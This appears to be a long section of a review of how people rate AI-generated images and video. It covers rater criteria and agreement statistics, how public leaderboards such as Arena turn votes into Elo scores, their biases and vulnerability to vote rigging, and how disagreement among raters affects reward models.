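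Some apparent cultural differences between raters are probably differences in how carefully they worked. When Otani and colleagues restricted their pilot to crowd raters in English-speaking countries, the average fidelity score for generated images fell by about a point. The unrestricted group had rushed through the task, so carelessness is a likelier explanation for its higher scores than a cultural tendency to be more forgiving.

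The best-documented differences are in what raters know. Participants in community workshops run by Johnson and colleagues raised details that an outsider would miss, such as which decoration is acceptable on a Kasavu saree. For that question, someone from Kerala with no design training would be an expert rater, but a graphic designer from London would not. The participants still disagreed about many of the images, so one person can't speak for a whole community.

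To measure cultural taste, researchers could show the same images to many raters in each of several countries. They would then compare how often two people from the same country agree with how often two people from different countries do. If the two rates were about equal, nationality would have little to do with the disagreement. If people agreed much more with others from their own country, a single worldwide ranking would hide that different models win in different places. All raters would need the same instructions in a language they read well, and the researchers would have to check that raters in every country were taking similar care.

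## What makes generated video harder to rate than images?

Most of the evidence so far comes from still images, which raters can inspect for as long as they like. A generated clip can have all the faults of an image, plus others that appear only over time. Suppose the bakery wants a ten-second advertisement instead of a poster, with the prompt "a baker puts three croissants on a blue plate and says 'Fresh at seven' as the camera moves in".

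| Criterion | What the rater judges | A possible fault |
|---|---|---|
| Motion quality | Whether movement is smooth, natural and lively | The baker's arm moves in jerks |
| Temporal consistency | Whether people and objects stay the same from frame to frame | The white apron turns striped |
| Physical plausibility | Whether events obey everyday physics | A croissant floats up off the plate |
| Camera movement | Whether the camera does what the prompt or the story needs | The camera pulls back |
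| Sound | Whether speech, effects and music are clear, correct and in time | The baker speaks with closed lips |

Some developers divide these criteria further. ByteDance's technical report *Seedance 1.5 pro* (2025) lists four criteria for sound: prompt following, technical quality, timing against the picture and emotional effect. If the baker speaks clearly but in the wrong dialect, the clip fails only on prompt following. For camera work, the experts in ByteDance's next report, *Seedance 2.0* (2026), look for problems such as uneven pacing and cuts that cross to the wrong side of the action, which can make two people seem to swap places.

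Consistency is harder to judge in a story with several shots, because a character's face can change at a cut even if each shot has no flaws on its own. *MSVBench* (2026), a benchmark for such stories, had ten raters with animation backgrounds score consistency separately from motion and visual quality.

A model can also do well on one criterion by doing badly on another. If the subject of a video barely moves, little can go wrong. ByteDance found that several leading models generated slow motion, which made their videos look more stable but less lively, so it added "vividness" to its motion criterion. An evaluation that measured only smoothness would reward the slow clips. This may also partly explain why *EvalCrafter*'s raters preferred videos with little movement.

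The wording of a question can blur these criteria. *TV2TV* (2025) asked raters which of two clips of generated video-game footage had better "visual quality". Its examples of poor quality included flicker, jumping through walls and a player who hardly moves. These are faults of appearance, physics and motion, so two raters could choose the same clip for unrelated reasons.

### Watching the clips

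At 16 frames a second, a fault that lasts three frames is visible for less than a fifth of a second. A rater watching someone's face could easily miss a sixth finger. Raters in *GenVideoLens* (2026), who looked for signs that clips were AI-generated, could replay each clip as often as they wanted. But a rater who watches five times will probably find more faults than one who watches once, so organisers should fix the number of viewings or record it. The right number depends on the purpose, since a film editor cares about faults that someone scrolling past an advertisement would not notice.

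Pairwise comparison is also more awkward with video. When two clips play side by side, a rater can follow only one closely, and two soundtracks at once are unintelligible. When they play in turn, the rater has to compare the second clip with a memory of the first. Seedance 2.0 makes clips of up to 15 seconds, so watching a pair of the longest ones twice takes a minute. Larger datasets multiply this effort. Video-Bench, which *Aligning Human Sense* (Zhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) used for training, has four ratings on each of nine criteria for 8,799 clips, or nearly 317,000 ratings.

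A crowd rater might watch a video on a phone with the sound off, so some teams control the viewing conditions. *Multi-Dimensional Quality Assessment for AI-Generated Human-Centric Videos* (2026) brought 33 people into a laboratory instead of using a crowd, and *LOVE* (2025) seated its raters about 60 cm from the screen. When *TV2TV* asked raters whether a caption matched a particular action, it added the words START and STOP to the clip to help them find the right moment.

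### Length, resolution and frame rate

If one model always produces shorter or sharper clips, raters can recognize its videos even when the models' names are hidden. For *VideoScore*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2024) tried to remove such clues from about 33,600 clips made by 11 models, cropping the watermark from Pika's videos and converting every clip to eight frames a second.

The conversion also changed what the raters were judging. Pika's clips originally had 24 frames a second, so the conversion removed two of every three frames, along with any fault that appeared only in those frames. Text2Video-Zero produced four frames a second, so another program had to generate roughly every second frame, which could have made the motion look smoother or added faults. The clips still differed in size, from 256 × 256 pixels to 1024 × 576, and only Hotshot-XL's lasted one second, so an attentive rater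 could have learned to recognise some of the models.

It is unclear how much resolution affects raters' votes. Seedance 2.0 came first in a public arena with 720p video, ahead of a rival at 1080p, and ByteDance suggests that better motion mattered more than resolution. But the two models differ in many other ways. Showing raters the same clips at both resolutions would be a better test.

Whether to convert clips to the same format depends on the purpose of the comparison. Someone choosing a product should see what each model delivers, including its resolution. A researcher comparing motion should match the clips' formats as closely as possible and report what the conversion removed.

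### VideoScore's annotation trials

Before the main rating began, He and colleagues tested their raters on 30 clips and then on 100. The raters scored each clip as bad, average or good on five criteria, including "dynamic degree" (how much the clip moves) and "factual consistency" (whether it fits common sense and physics).

| Criterion | Matching scores, 30 clips | Fleiss' kappa | Matching scores, 100 clips | Fleiss' kappa |
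|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual quality | 73.3% | 0.369 | 78.7% | 0.088 |
| Temporal consistency | 70.6% | 0.414 | 69.9% | 0.562 |
| Dynamic degree | 72.2% | 0.413 | 91.3% | 0.565 |
| Prompt alignment | 67.8% | 0.490 | 57.0% | 0.125 |
| Factual consistency | 63.3% | 0.265 | 72.7% | −0.089 |

*SoliReward* (Lian, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) cites the second trial as a warning against multi-level scores. It describes the trial's kappa as below 0.1 and attributes this to unclear boundaries between neighbouring scores. That figure applies only to visual quality and factual consistency. Kappa for temporal consistency and dynamic degree was higher than for any criterion in the first trial. SoliReward's own raters agreed more when passing or failing one clip (alpha 0.49) than when choosing between two (0.35).

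The low kappa for visual quality looks like another case of the kappa paradox, since the share of matching scores rose. Together, the kappa and the share of matching scores imply chance agreement of at least 77%, which means that close to nine in ten scores fell on the same point of the three-point scale. So the second batch probably contained few clips that stood out.

He et al. reported rater agreement (kappa and alpha) of around 0.4 or 0.5 and judged this enough to go ahead. Those figures describe the first trial fairly well, but in the larger one kappa was 0.125 or less on three of the five criteria. They acknowledge that the trials may not represent agreement on the whole dataset. During the main work, they also found several raters who were too lenient and corrected them.

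A year later, much of the same team cut the criteria from five to three in *VideoScore2* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2025). They dropped dynamic degree because it depends mostly on the prompt, and made temporal consistency part of visual quality. Fifteen raters first did pilot rounds of 30 to 50 videos with feedback from reviewers, then gave scores from 1 to 5 with a short comment on each. Reviewers later checked 10–20% of the work.

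Alpha in two new trials was between 0.78 and 0.92. The simpler criteria may not explain this agreement, because the two criteria that were removed were the ones on which raters had agreed most in the larger 2024 trial. The feedback may have helped. The choice of videos may also have raised alpha, because the videos for each prompt came from ten models ranging from poor to very good, and raters agree more when differences in quality are obvious. The figures are also imprecise because each trial had only 30 videos.

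The simplification also means that a low score for visual quality no longer shows whether the picture was blurred or flickered. Some final scores are not purely human, because the team also had an AI model, Claude 4 Sonnet, score the videos and averaged the human and AI scores when they differed by two points. In one check, 14% of 14,853 scores differed by that much.

### Do raters agree less about motion?

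It would be natural to expect motion to cause the most disagreement, but the alphas don't show this.

| Dataset | Motion or temporal consistency | Prompt alignment | Visual quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoScore, 30 clips | 0.453 | 0.540 | 0.481 |
| VideoScore, 100 clips | 0.579 | 0.205 | 0.078 |
| VideoScore2, first trial | – | 0.827 | 0.921 |
| VideoScore2, second trial | – | 0.776 | 0.906 |
| T2VHE, trained laboratory raters | 0.321 | 0.236 | 0.339 |

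Comparisons within a row are safer than comparisons between rows, because the tasks and videos differed from row to row. Motion came last only in the smaller VideoScore trial. Prompt alignment came last in three of the five rows, which is surprising because it seems a fairly factual criterion. This may be because a video prompt contains more to check, including whether each action happens and in what order.

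*WorldReasonBench* (2026), which tests whether generators can predict what happens next in a scene, reports an alpha of 0.744. That figure is for a score combining reasoning, temporal consistency and aesthetics, so it can't be compared directly with the figures for single criteria.

In *IsoVRBench*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) tested whether people can see a fault when it is the only planned difference between two clips. They damaged generated clips of about five seconds, each in one way. Raters compared each damaged clip with its original and could call a tie. The table gives, for each fault, the share of 45 pairs in which raters preferred the original on the relevant criterion.

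| Fault | Criterion | Preferred the original |
|---|---|---|
| Six segments of the clip in the wrong order | Motion | 100% |
| A few frames held to make the motion stutter | Motion | 93% |
| One detail of the prompt changed | Prompt alignment | 98% |
| Only 8 rounds of noise removal instead of 50 | Visual quality | 84% |

Raters also called a tie on all 64 control pairs, in which both clips were identical. So people can clearly see motion faults, at least large ones. The test doesn't show how often people miss a brief fault, because the stuttering clips held each frame for about half a second and the reordering affected the whole clip.

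Agreement was much lower when Li and colleagues asked for a choice between the outputs of three similar generators. Across three rounds of votes on the same pairs, the answers matched 59.4% of the time, with a kappa of 0.18. Careless clicking is an unlikely explanation, because within each round only 2% of the sets of three choices formed a cycle (A over B, B over C, but C over A), compared with 25% for random answers. The differences between these generators were probably small, and raters may have weighed them differently, for example in whether a better-looking face made up for a stutter.

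### How developers test their own models

The Seedance reports describe their criteria in detail. Film directors helped define the criteria for Seedance 1.5 pro, and experts in film production, cinematography and design scored videos from 1 to 5 and compared them in pairs. For Seedance 2.0, ByteDance brought in experts from advertising and game production for blind reviews of subjective qualities, such as aesthetics, and used software to assess more objective ones, such as motion stability.

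Besides average scores, ByteDance reports the share of clips that score at least 3 ("usability"), at least 4 ("satisfaction") and 5 ("delight"). The choice of threshold can change which model ranks higher. On aesthetics, Seedance 1.5 had a slightly larger share of usable clips than Seedance 2.0 (96.9% against 96.3%), but a much smaller share that scored at least 4 (21.8% against 61.7%).

Neither report's account of its evaluation gives the number of raters, the number of prompts or any measure of rater agreement. The percentages in the Seedance 2.0 results do allow an estimate of how many text-to-video clips were rated. Those for Seedance 2.0 fit a total of 326 clips (97.55%, for instance, is 318 out of 326), while those for OpenAI's Sora 2 Pro fit 315 and those for Google's Veo 3.1 fit 289. Sora and Veo may have refused some of the prompts, in which case the models were not all judged on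 the same set.

The results for individual kinds of prompt seem to be based on very few clips. Seedance 2.0 averaged 4.43 for motion on prompts that describe several distinct subjects, which is 31 divided by 7. Other averages in that category are also whole numbers divided by 7, so each model was probably rated on seven clips, with one whole-number score per clip. Each score could have come from one expert or from a panel's consensus. Seedance 2.0's overall lead on motion, 3.75 against 3.10 for the runner-up, is too large to be explained by a few unusual clips. But ByteDance chose the prompts, criteria and raters, and other experts might have seen a smaller gap.

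Other developers rely on Good–Same–Bad comparisons, in which the rater says whether the new model's clip is better than a rival's, about the same or worse. *TeleBoost* (2026) argues that "same" suits video because differences can be subtle. *Vorch-Human* (2026), which presents a generator of videos of people, reports a net score for some comparisons:

net score = (G − B) / N,

where G and B are the numbers of "good" and "bad" answers and N is the total, including "same". Against LongCat-Video-Avatar-1.5, the new model won on the naturalness of motion by 58.5% to 11.6% in clips of one person, a net score of +46.9 points. It lost on visual quality by 34.9% to 21.8%, or −13.1 points. A single overall vote would have hidden this trade-off.

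A "win rate" is harder to interpret because developers treat ties differently. *TeleBoost* reports an overall win rate of 71.18% and a margin of 32.71 points. If the margin is wins minus losses, counting each tie as half a win would give a win rate of 50 + 32.71 / 2, or about 66.4%. The published rate is higher, so its calculation must treat ties more favourably, perhaps by leaving them out.

The number of prompts varies widely too. *LongCat-Video Technical Report* used 500 for its human evaluation of text-to-video models, and *Motif-Video 2B* (2026) used 40. A language model wrote the 40 from a public prompting guide so that they wouldn't favour the developers' training data. Raters clearly preferred the larger Wan2.1-14B to Motif on prompt following and visual fidelity, despite Motif's high score on VBench, an automatic benchmark. Forty prompts can reveal a gap that wide but would be too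 few to rank closely matched models.

### Which image methods still work?

Blind display, random left–right order, a tie option and separate criteria work for video as well as images. Image rubrics also work for faults within a frame. In the laboratory study, 33 participants judged "spatial quality" by treating the video as a series of images, while flicker and stutter were scored separately as "temporal quality".

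Raters of video have to judge the order of the frames as well as the frames themselves. The reordered clips in *IsoVRBench* contain the same frames as the originals, so a rater who saw the frames as separate photographs would have no reason to score the two versions differently. People who watched the clips noticed the fault every time.

Having raters paint over artifacts gave much higher agreement than a Likert scale for images, but it is the method that needs the most adapting for video. Two raters could notice the same fault, such as a croissant that melts, but pause the clip at different moments and paint different areas. Organisers could have raters mark when the fault starts and ends, then paint it on the frame where it looks worst.

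## How far can rankings from public voting sites be trusted?

Many people use leaderboards to find out which image or video model is best. Arena (formerly LMArena) and Artificial Analysis publish the best-known ones. Both started with votes from the public, but Artificial Analysis now uses evaluators it screens itself. Of the two, only Arena still ranks models by the votes of anyone who visits.

### From votes to points

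Both companies turn votes into strengths with the Bradley–Terry model, as the MOSS-Image team did. Rapidata's *Finding the subjective truth*, a report by a company that sells human votes, explains how a computer can find those strengths. Let wᵢⱼ be the number of times model i beat model j. Every strength p starts at 1, and the computer keeps replacing each one with

pᵢ = [Σⱼ wᵢⱼ pⱼ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)] / [Σⱼ wⱼᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)]

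until the numbers settle. (The published formula has one pair of subscripts reversed.) The chance that i beats j is then pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ).

Suppose A beats B in 60 of 100 votes, and B beats C in 60 of 100. Their estimated strengths are then in the ratio 2.25 : 1.5 : 1, so A should beat C 69% of the time, although nobody has compared the two. Arenas depend on this kind of inference because 88 models make 3,828 pairs.

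Both companies also convert the strengths to the Elo scale. In chess, Elo ratings change after every game. A winner whose chance of winning was E gains K(1 − E) points, where K is a fixed step, so recent games count for more. That suits a chess player who may be improving, but an image model normally stays the same. Artificial Analysis' *Image Generation Benchmarking Methodology* therefore fits all the votes at once, and so, according to Arena's *FAQ*, does Arena. On the Elo scale,

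P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rⱼ − Rᵢ) / 400)),

where R is a model's rating.

| Lead in points | Expected win rate |
|---|---|
| 4 | 50.6% |
| 30 | 54% |
| 104 | 65% |
| 242 | 80% |

GPT Image 2 reportedly led the runner-up by 242 points in April 2026, which would mean winning four out of five comparisons between the two. Most leads are much smaller.

Only differences between ratings are meaningful, because the zero point is arbitrary. In late November 2026, Qwen-Image-2.1, the best open model for art prompts on Arena, was about 200 points behind the leader, so it should win only about a quarter of their comparisons. Arena listed it at "86% of the frontier score", which makes the two sound close. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would raise that figure to 92% without changing any predicted win rate.

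#### How many votes are enough?

To measure one win rate p to within a margin m, with 95% confidence, takes about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

independent votes. For two closely matched models and a margin of two percentage points, n is about 2,400. Two percentage points are worth about 14 Elo points. Distinguishing a 30-point lead from an even split takes just over 500 direct votes, and a four-point lead takes about 29,000. The full Bradley–Terry fit also uses indirect evidence, so not all of it has to come from votes between the same two models.

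Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, requires at least 1,000 votes before a model joins the leaderboard. The same formula gives a margin of about 22 points either way for 1,000 votes against equally strong opponents. The published intervals match this well. In March 2026, Arena gave a Luma video model with 1,057 votes an interval of ±23 points, and the model could have ranked anywhere from 15th to 27th.

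Even huge numbers of votes can't always separate models. Arena's image-editing leaderboard of 22 May 2026 had five models between 1387 and 1392 points. Any of them could have ranked second or sixth, even though one had more than half a million votes.

Artificial Analysis warns that its intervals may be slightly too narrow because, like those in the MOSS-Image vote, they treat all votes as independent.

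Voters can also give more information at a time by ranking several outputs together, since ordering four images yields six pairwise results. In *K-Sort Arena*, Li et al. used this method, and their rankings settled 16.3 times faster than with ordinary Elo. Arena would probably gain less from adopting it, because some of the speedup came from choosing more informative match-ups and the baseline was Elo rather than a fit to all the votes.

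### Whose prompts and whose votes?

A visitor to Arena types a prompt, sees outputs from two unnamed models and votes. The site then reveals the names. Visitors can also compare two models they pick by name, but Arena doesn't count those votes. genai4a11's *Chatbot Arena*, an online guide to the original text version, lists four buttons: A, B, "tie" and "both are bad".

Arena analysed more than 4 million image prompts and introduced seven overlapping categories: commercial design, 3D modelling, cartoons and fantasy, photorealistic and cinematic images, art, portraits, and text rendering. About 43% of the prompts were photorealistic or cinematic, and about 10% were for 3D work. A language model removes roughly 15% of prompts because they are unsuitable, such as requests for a plain-text résumé.

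Artificial Analysis writes its own prompts, using examples from real users as a guide. The prompts cover ten uses, such as advertising and interface design, and nine abilities, such as lighting and text rendering. It gives every combination of use and ability equal weight, so a model that is good at floor plans gains as much as one that is good at holiday photos, even if people rarely ask for floor plans. All the prompts are in English. Evaluators see short hints about what to look for.

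The company replaces some prompts every month. It flags a prompt for retirement if the higher-ranked model wins on it no more often than chance. This keeps the test sensitive to differences between models, but it also removes requests that most models handle equally well, so the gaps on the leaderboard will tend to be larger than the differences people notice in everyday use.

Neither company explains in its methodology how it counts refusals, and the choice could considerably affect the rating of a model that refuses many prompts. If the company drops refused prompts, the rating reflects only the prompts the model attempted, but if it counts refusals as losses, the rating also reflects how often the model refuses.

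### Who is ahead?

The table combines three leaderboards from Artificial Analysis with three from Arena. Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard* and *Image Editing Leaderboard* date from 29 September 2026, and its *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* dates from June. The most recent Arena results are for art prompts and single-image editing, and neither listing includes intervals. The Arena video board lists companies rather than models.

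| Board | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text to image, Artificial Analysis, 29 September | GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst, 1195 ± 9 | GPT Image 2.5 Flare, 1189 ± 9 | GPT Image 2, 1171 ± 9 |
| Text to image (art only), Arena, 29 November | GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst, 1422 | GPT Image 2.6 Sunburst, 1418 | GPT Image 2.5 Flare, 1391 |
| Image editing, Artificial Analysis, 29 September | GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst, 1181 ± 8 | GPT Image 2.5 Flare, 1162 ± 8 | MAI-Image-2.6, 1135 ± 8 |
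| Image editing, Arena, 16 November | GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst, 1519 | GPT Image 2.5 Flare, 1484 | GPT Image 2.6 Sunburst, 1481 |
| Text to video with sound, Artificial Analysis, June | Seedance 2.0, 1211 ± 9 | HappyHorse-1.0, 1211 ± 10 | Kling 3.0 Omni, 1099 ± 9 |
| Text to video, Arena, 12 May | ByteDance, 1457 ± 9 | Alibaba, 1435 ± 9 | Google, 1372 ± 11 |

OpenAI clearly leads in images. The video rows are out of date because Arena has since added Seedance 2.5, MiniMax H3 and Alibaba's Wan 3.0 (*Leaderboard Changelog*, 2026). Wan 3.0 debuted in Arena's top three for video in early September, according to 凤凰网's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary on a Chinese news site.

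Sound can change the result for video. Seedance and HappyHorse were level when the videos had sound, but HappyHorse led by 84 points on Artificial Analysis's silent board, enough to win about 62% of comparisons.

### One model, several ranks

Krea 3 Ultra reportedly ranked fourth, fifth and eighth on three editing boards in October 2026. Arena had added it to two boards on 20 October, one for editing a single picture and one for edits that use several. A model that is good at removing a lamp-post from a photograph may be bad at putting a person from one picture into the room from another.

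A model can lose several places in a ranking without getting any worse. By 16 November, Krea 3 Ultra was 11th on Arena's single-image board, but three of the ten models above it had probably just arrived, since they were missing from the company's log up to 26 October. Without them it would have been eighth. The gap between eighth and 11th place was only 15 points, which means the higher-ranked model would be expected to win 52% of votes between the two.

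Prompts and voters matter as well. On the Artificial Analysis editing board, Meta's Muse Image was five points behind GPT Image 2, or practically level. On Arena's board it was 62 points behind, which means GPT Image 2 should win 59% of the time. Quality settings don't obviously explain the larger gap on Arena, which tested GPT Image 2 at medium quality while Artificial Analysis tested it at high. The boards differ in both prompts and voters, so we can't tell from this comparison which made the difference.

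### Who chooses to vote?

Arena describes its voters as enthusiasts, students, researchers, developers and everyday users, but does not say what share each group makes up. People who enjoy testing image models may want different things from people who need a picture for a shop window.

The scores for GPT Image 2 suggest that the mix of voters can matter a lot. On 5 May 2026, Arena updated the model's score and said the new one reflected its "full user base", which implies that the earlier votes came from a narrower group. On 3 June, an OpenAI model, almost certainly GPT Image 2, led Arena's ranking by 104 points, down from 242.

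New rivals explain very little of the change. The runner-up, from Reve, had only just joined, but a Google model in third place was 115 points behind the leader. Arena's log shows no new Google model on that board since late April, so this one was already there when the original lead was reported. It must have been at least 242 points behind then, which means its gap had shrunk by at least 127 points. Different users also bring different prompts, and Arena doesn't separate the effect of the users from that of the prompts.

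### Quick votes and vivid pictures

Visitors can vote after only a glance unless the site prevents it. Artificial Analysis makes its evaluators spend a minimum time with each image, and its *Video Generation Benchmarking Methodology* requires them to watch at least eight seconds of each clip. About one in five of the company's text-to-video match-ups is a test of the evaluator, with an answer on which people strongly agree. If an evaluator fails these tests, the company deletes every vote from that session. Arena's FAQ mentions no minimum viewing time.

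Random clicks mostly shrink the gaps between models and usually leave their order unchanged. If a model wins 80% of careful votes but a fifth of voters click at random, it will win 74% overall, and its lead will fall from about 240 points to about 180. When Arena removed the unsuitable prompts, the gaps widened, as strong models gained points and weak ones lost them.

Hasty votes distort a ranking more if they all err in the same direction. People who glance at two small pictures may favour the brighter one and miss a sixth finger on a hand. This is plausible, especially since attractive faces raised people's scores for image quality in the study by Mannering and colleagues, but neither company has published a test of it. A simple test would be to show some voters the original images and others the same images with stronger colours.

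On Arena, 43% of prompts are in the photorealistic and cinematic category, so a model that excels at photographs will do well on the overall board even if voters have no special liking for photographs. In January 2026, Qwen-Image-2512 ranked 13th overall on Arena but sixth for portraits. Most of the video prompts at Artificial Analysis are also photorealistic.

Arena has found and corrected one bias that has nothing to do with quality. When it turned some ordinary chats into comparisons, voters favoured the answer on the left. Arena added a term for this to the Bradley–Terry model:

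P(i beats j) = σ(θᵢ − θⱼ + βx).

Here σ is the logistic function, x records which side model i was on, and β is the bias, estimated along with the strengths θ. Arena made the correction on its text, vision, search and document boards, but its announcement doesn't mention the boards for generated images and video. The same method could adjust for brightness or colour saturation, but saturation is partly a matter of quality, so correcting for it would also remove some real preferences.

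### Testing in private

Developers can test several variants of an unreleased model on Arena under code names. Arena gives them the results privately and shares conversation data with them. They can then release the variant that did best.

Some of that variant's success will be luck. Suppose a developer tests five equally good variants with 1,000 votes each. The highest score will be about 13 points too high on average, because it is the highest of five. Arena labels such a score "preliminary" until the model has collected enough new votes after its release. These new votes should remove most of the luck.

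If a variant suits Arena's voters better than it suits other people, new Arena votes can't correct for that. Its lead on Arena would be real but might not carry over to a design studio. The best protection is to compare Arena's results with those from a different group of voters using different prompts.

High ranks are valuable advertising. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (2026) put the rank in its headline and reported a gain of 79 points over the previous version, which corresponds to an expected win rate of 61%. On the Artificial Analysis leaderboard in September, the gap was 45 points, or an expected win rate of 56%. The new version was still clearly better, but by less than the announcement suggested.

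Arena also has a commercial interest, because it sells evaluations to the laboratories whose models it ranks. It reports annualised revenue of $100 million. That isn't evidence of favouritism, and other researchers can examine the ranking code, which the company released as *Arena-Rank*. But outsiders can recalculate scores only from the votes that Arena publishes, which are only a fraction of the total. Artificial Analysis states that it takes no money for listings or favourable results.

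### Could someone rig the vote?

Blind voting works only if voters can't tell which model made which output. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) reports that an attacker could identify the chatbot behind an answer more than 95% of the time, and so could consistently vote for a favourite or against a rival. In an offline simulation of Arena's chatbot ranking without bot protection, roughly a thousand votes were enough to change the leaderboard. The researchers then worked with Arena's developers to add defences.

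A thousand false votes would move an image model's rating further if the model had few honest votes. The Reve model that was second in June had 3,455 votes. If it had won half of them against equal opponents, another 1,000 wins would have raised its rating by about 80 points. The OpenAI model in first place had 44,141 votes, and the same attack would have raised a model with that many by only about eight points. New models are therefore the easiest to manipulate, and their ranks also attract the most attention.

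An attacker can't choose which models appear. If 88 models came up equally often, each would appear in one battle out of 44, so casting 1,000 votes on one model would take about 44,000 battles. That many battles from one source should be fairly easy to spot. A developer could recognise its own images more easily than others could, by hiding a watermark in them. The 2025 paper shows that text rankings without effective defences are vulnerable, but it doesn't show that anyone has rigged an image board.

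### Votes by the million

Companies that don't want to wait for volunteers can buy votes. Rapidata distributes short tasks through mobile apps. For its comparison of four image models, it collected more than 2 million votes from 144,292 people in 145 countries within days. Participants answered up to three questions in a session. Each question asked which image they preferred, which was more plausible, or which better matched the text prompt. When the question was about matching the prompt, the prompt appeared one word at a time, and people had to confirm that they had read it before choosing.

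This avoids some of the self-selection on Arena, because most of these people presumably didn't set out to test image models. But compared with the world's population, young people were still over-represented, and Asia and North America were slightly under-represented.

The number of votes also makes the results look more precise than they are. Each pair of models received about 117,000 votes on each question, which would give a margin of error of 0.3 percentage points if the votes were independent. But the votes covered only 282 prompts. In the extreme case where everyone agreed on each prompt, they would carry no more information than 282 independent votes, and the margin would be almost six points. The true margin is somewhere between the two. Learning how the models handle other requests would require more prompts, since adding voters would only give a better measure of opinion about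 these images.

Asking about preference and plausibility separately was useful because Stable Diffusion came last on preference but beat DALL-E 3 and Midjourney on plausibility. Rapidata attributes this to the model sometimes making a realistic picture that ignored the prompt.

*Beyond Image Preferences* (Kuhlmann-Joergensen, 2025) describes a later dataset of 1.5 million answers from 152,684 people. Rapidata gave more weight to people with higher "trust scores", which it based on their past performance. This is sensible for questions with a right answer, but on matters of taste it could reduce the influence of people with unusual preferences if Rapidata measures performance by agreement with others. Rapidata sells this service and presents the results as proof that it works, so a comparison repeated by an independent group with its own voters would be more convincing.

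### What the voting sites get right

Arena's founders designed it to solve a problem with fixed tests, which developers can train for, deliberately or not. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* promised a continuous stream of new prompts from real people, which nobody can memorise in advance. Visitors also ask for things that researchers wouldn't think of, and they know what they wanted, whereas a paid rater reading a stranger's prompt has to guess. Hiding the models' names removes most of the influence of well-known names, and there are enough votes to publish separate rankings for portraits or lettering.

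The strongest support for the rankings is that Artificial Analysis and Arena, which use different prompts and voters, both put GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst first for editing and Flare second. Sunburst leads Seedream 5.0 Pro by 75 points on one board and 127 on the other, so a buyer can be fairly confident that most people would prefer its edits to Seedream's. A buyer can't be as confident about whether people would prefer Muse Image or MAI-Image-2.5, because they are four points apart on the first board and level on the second.

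## How much of the disagreement is noise, and what does it do to models trained on the votes?

When voters split almost evenly between two models, the result alone doesn't show whether people clicked carelessly, saw no difference or wanted different things. More votes would cancel out careless clicks but can't resolve differences in taste.

The distinction between mistakes and differences in taste also matters for training. Developers use votes to train reward models, which predict which output people would prefer, and then adjust an image or video generator until its outputs score higher. A reward model that has learned raters' mistakes will pass them on to the generator. If two groups have opposite tastes, a reward model that averages them may lead the generator to produce only what the larger group likes.

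### Four reasons for a split vote

Suppose ten raters compare two bakery posters and divide six to four. The split could have any of these causes, or several at once.

| Cause | Example | Data that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Careless error | A rater means to choose A and clicks B | The same rater often answers differently the second time, even on easy pairs |
| Ambiguous prompt | The prompt doesn't say whether to use a photograph or a drawing | Raters agree once the prompt specifies it |
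| Near-equal outputs | The posters differ only in the grain of the table | Raters call a tie if they can, and otherwise change their answers on a second try |
| Stable taste | Some raters like dark backgrounds and others light ones | Each rater repeats the same answer, and the same raters side together on other prompts |

Preference noise, in the strict sense, is variation that would not recur if the same people answered the same question again, so only repeat ratings measure it directly. Researchers also need to know who cast each vote to detect differences in taste, and they need several votes per pair to find the pairs in which neither output is clearly better.

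The phone-screen votes in *DesignPref* come close to meeting all three needs. Peng and colleagues recorded who cast each vote and collected 20 votes on every pair. The missing piece is a true repeat test, since the 13 raters who later kept 92.7% of their choices could see their earlier answers. Haste is a weaker explanation for the disagreement than the planned 90 minutes suggested. In their later paper, Peng and colleagues report 2.5 to 4 hours of active work, or 15 to 24 seconds per pair. (They also describe the raters as ranging from design students to people with design-related jobs, whereas the first paper called them all professional designers.)

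The reasons raters wrote down are better evidence of stable taste. Peng and colleagues counted how often each person cited readability or visual polish, then repeatedly split the prompts into random halves and compared the counts. The typical correlation between halves was 0.92, so people who valued polish on some prompts tended to value it on others. The correlation was 0.84 for simple against feature-rich screens, 0.68 for the use of pictures and 0.53 for light against dark themes. These correlations are based on only 7 to 13 people, though, and they concern the explanations rather than the votes.

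For ambiguous prompts, the most useful data come from Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, who built a website where people could generate images from their own prompts. A visitor saw two images and chose one or called a tie, and the site then replaced the rejected image with a new one. The researchers also asked friends and colleagues to judge 500 of these pairs. The outsiders matched the original visitor 68.0% of the time, against 56.8% for chance. (Chance is above 50% because a tie earned half a point when the other answer was not a tie, so calling every pair a tie was a good strategy.)

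The visitors knew what picture they wanted, while the outsiders knew only the prompt. Some of the mismatch therefore comes from missing information, but the study doesn't measure how much. Researchers could find out by asking visitors to describe what they wanted and showing that description to half of the outsiders.

Near-equal outputs probably add noise too. Kirstain and colleagues report, without figures, that raters in their pilots agreed more when they could call a tie between two images than when they had to choose one.

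### What 62.4% agreement can mean

Two of the phone-screen raters agreed on 62.4% of the pairs. Suppose that every pair has one screen that people generally prefer, and that each rater independently picks it with probability p. Two raters agree when both pick it or both miss it, so

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.624, which gives p = (1 + √(2 × 0.624 − 1)) / 2 ≈ 0.75.

A majority of three raters then picks the preferred screen with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), or about 84%, and a majority of five does so about 90% of the time. If the deviations are mistakes, a single vote is wrong a quarter of the time and a majority of five is wrong about a tenth of the time.

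But very different situations produce the same agreement between two raters.

| What is happening | Two raters agree | One rater agrees with a repeat of the same vote | Two panels of five agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has the same preference but slips a quarter of the time | 62.5% | 62.5% | 81% |
| On every pair, three quarters of people firmly prefer one screen and a quarter the other | 62.5% | 100% | 81% |
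| Everyone agrees on a quarter of the pairs, and firm tastes divide people evenly on the rest | 62.5% | 100% | 62.5% |

When three quarters of people firmly prefer one screen, the other votes are accurate reports of a minority taste, not mistakes. The majority vote is still useful for finding the more popular screen, but a larger panel doesn't help with this when opinion divides evenly on most pairs.

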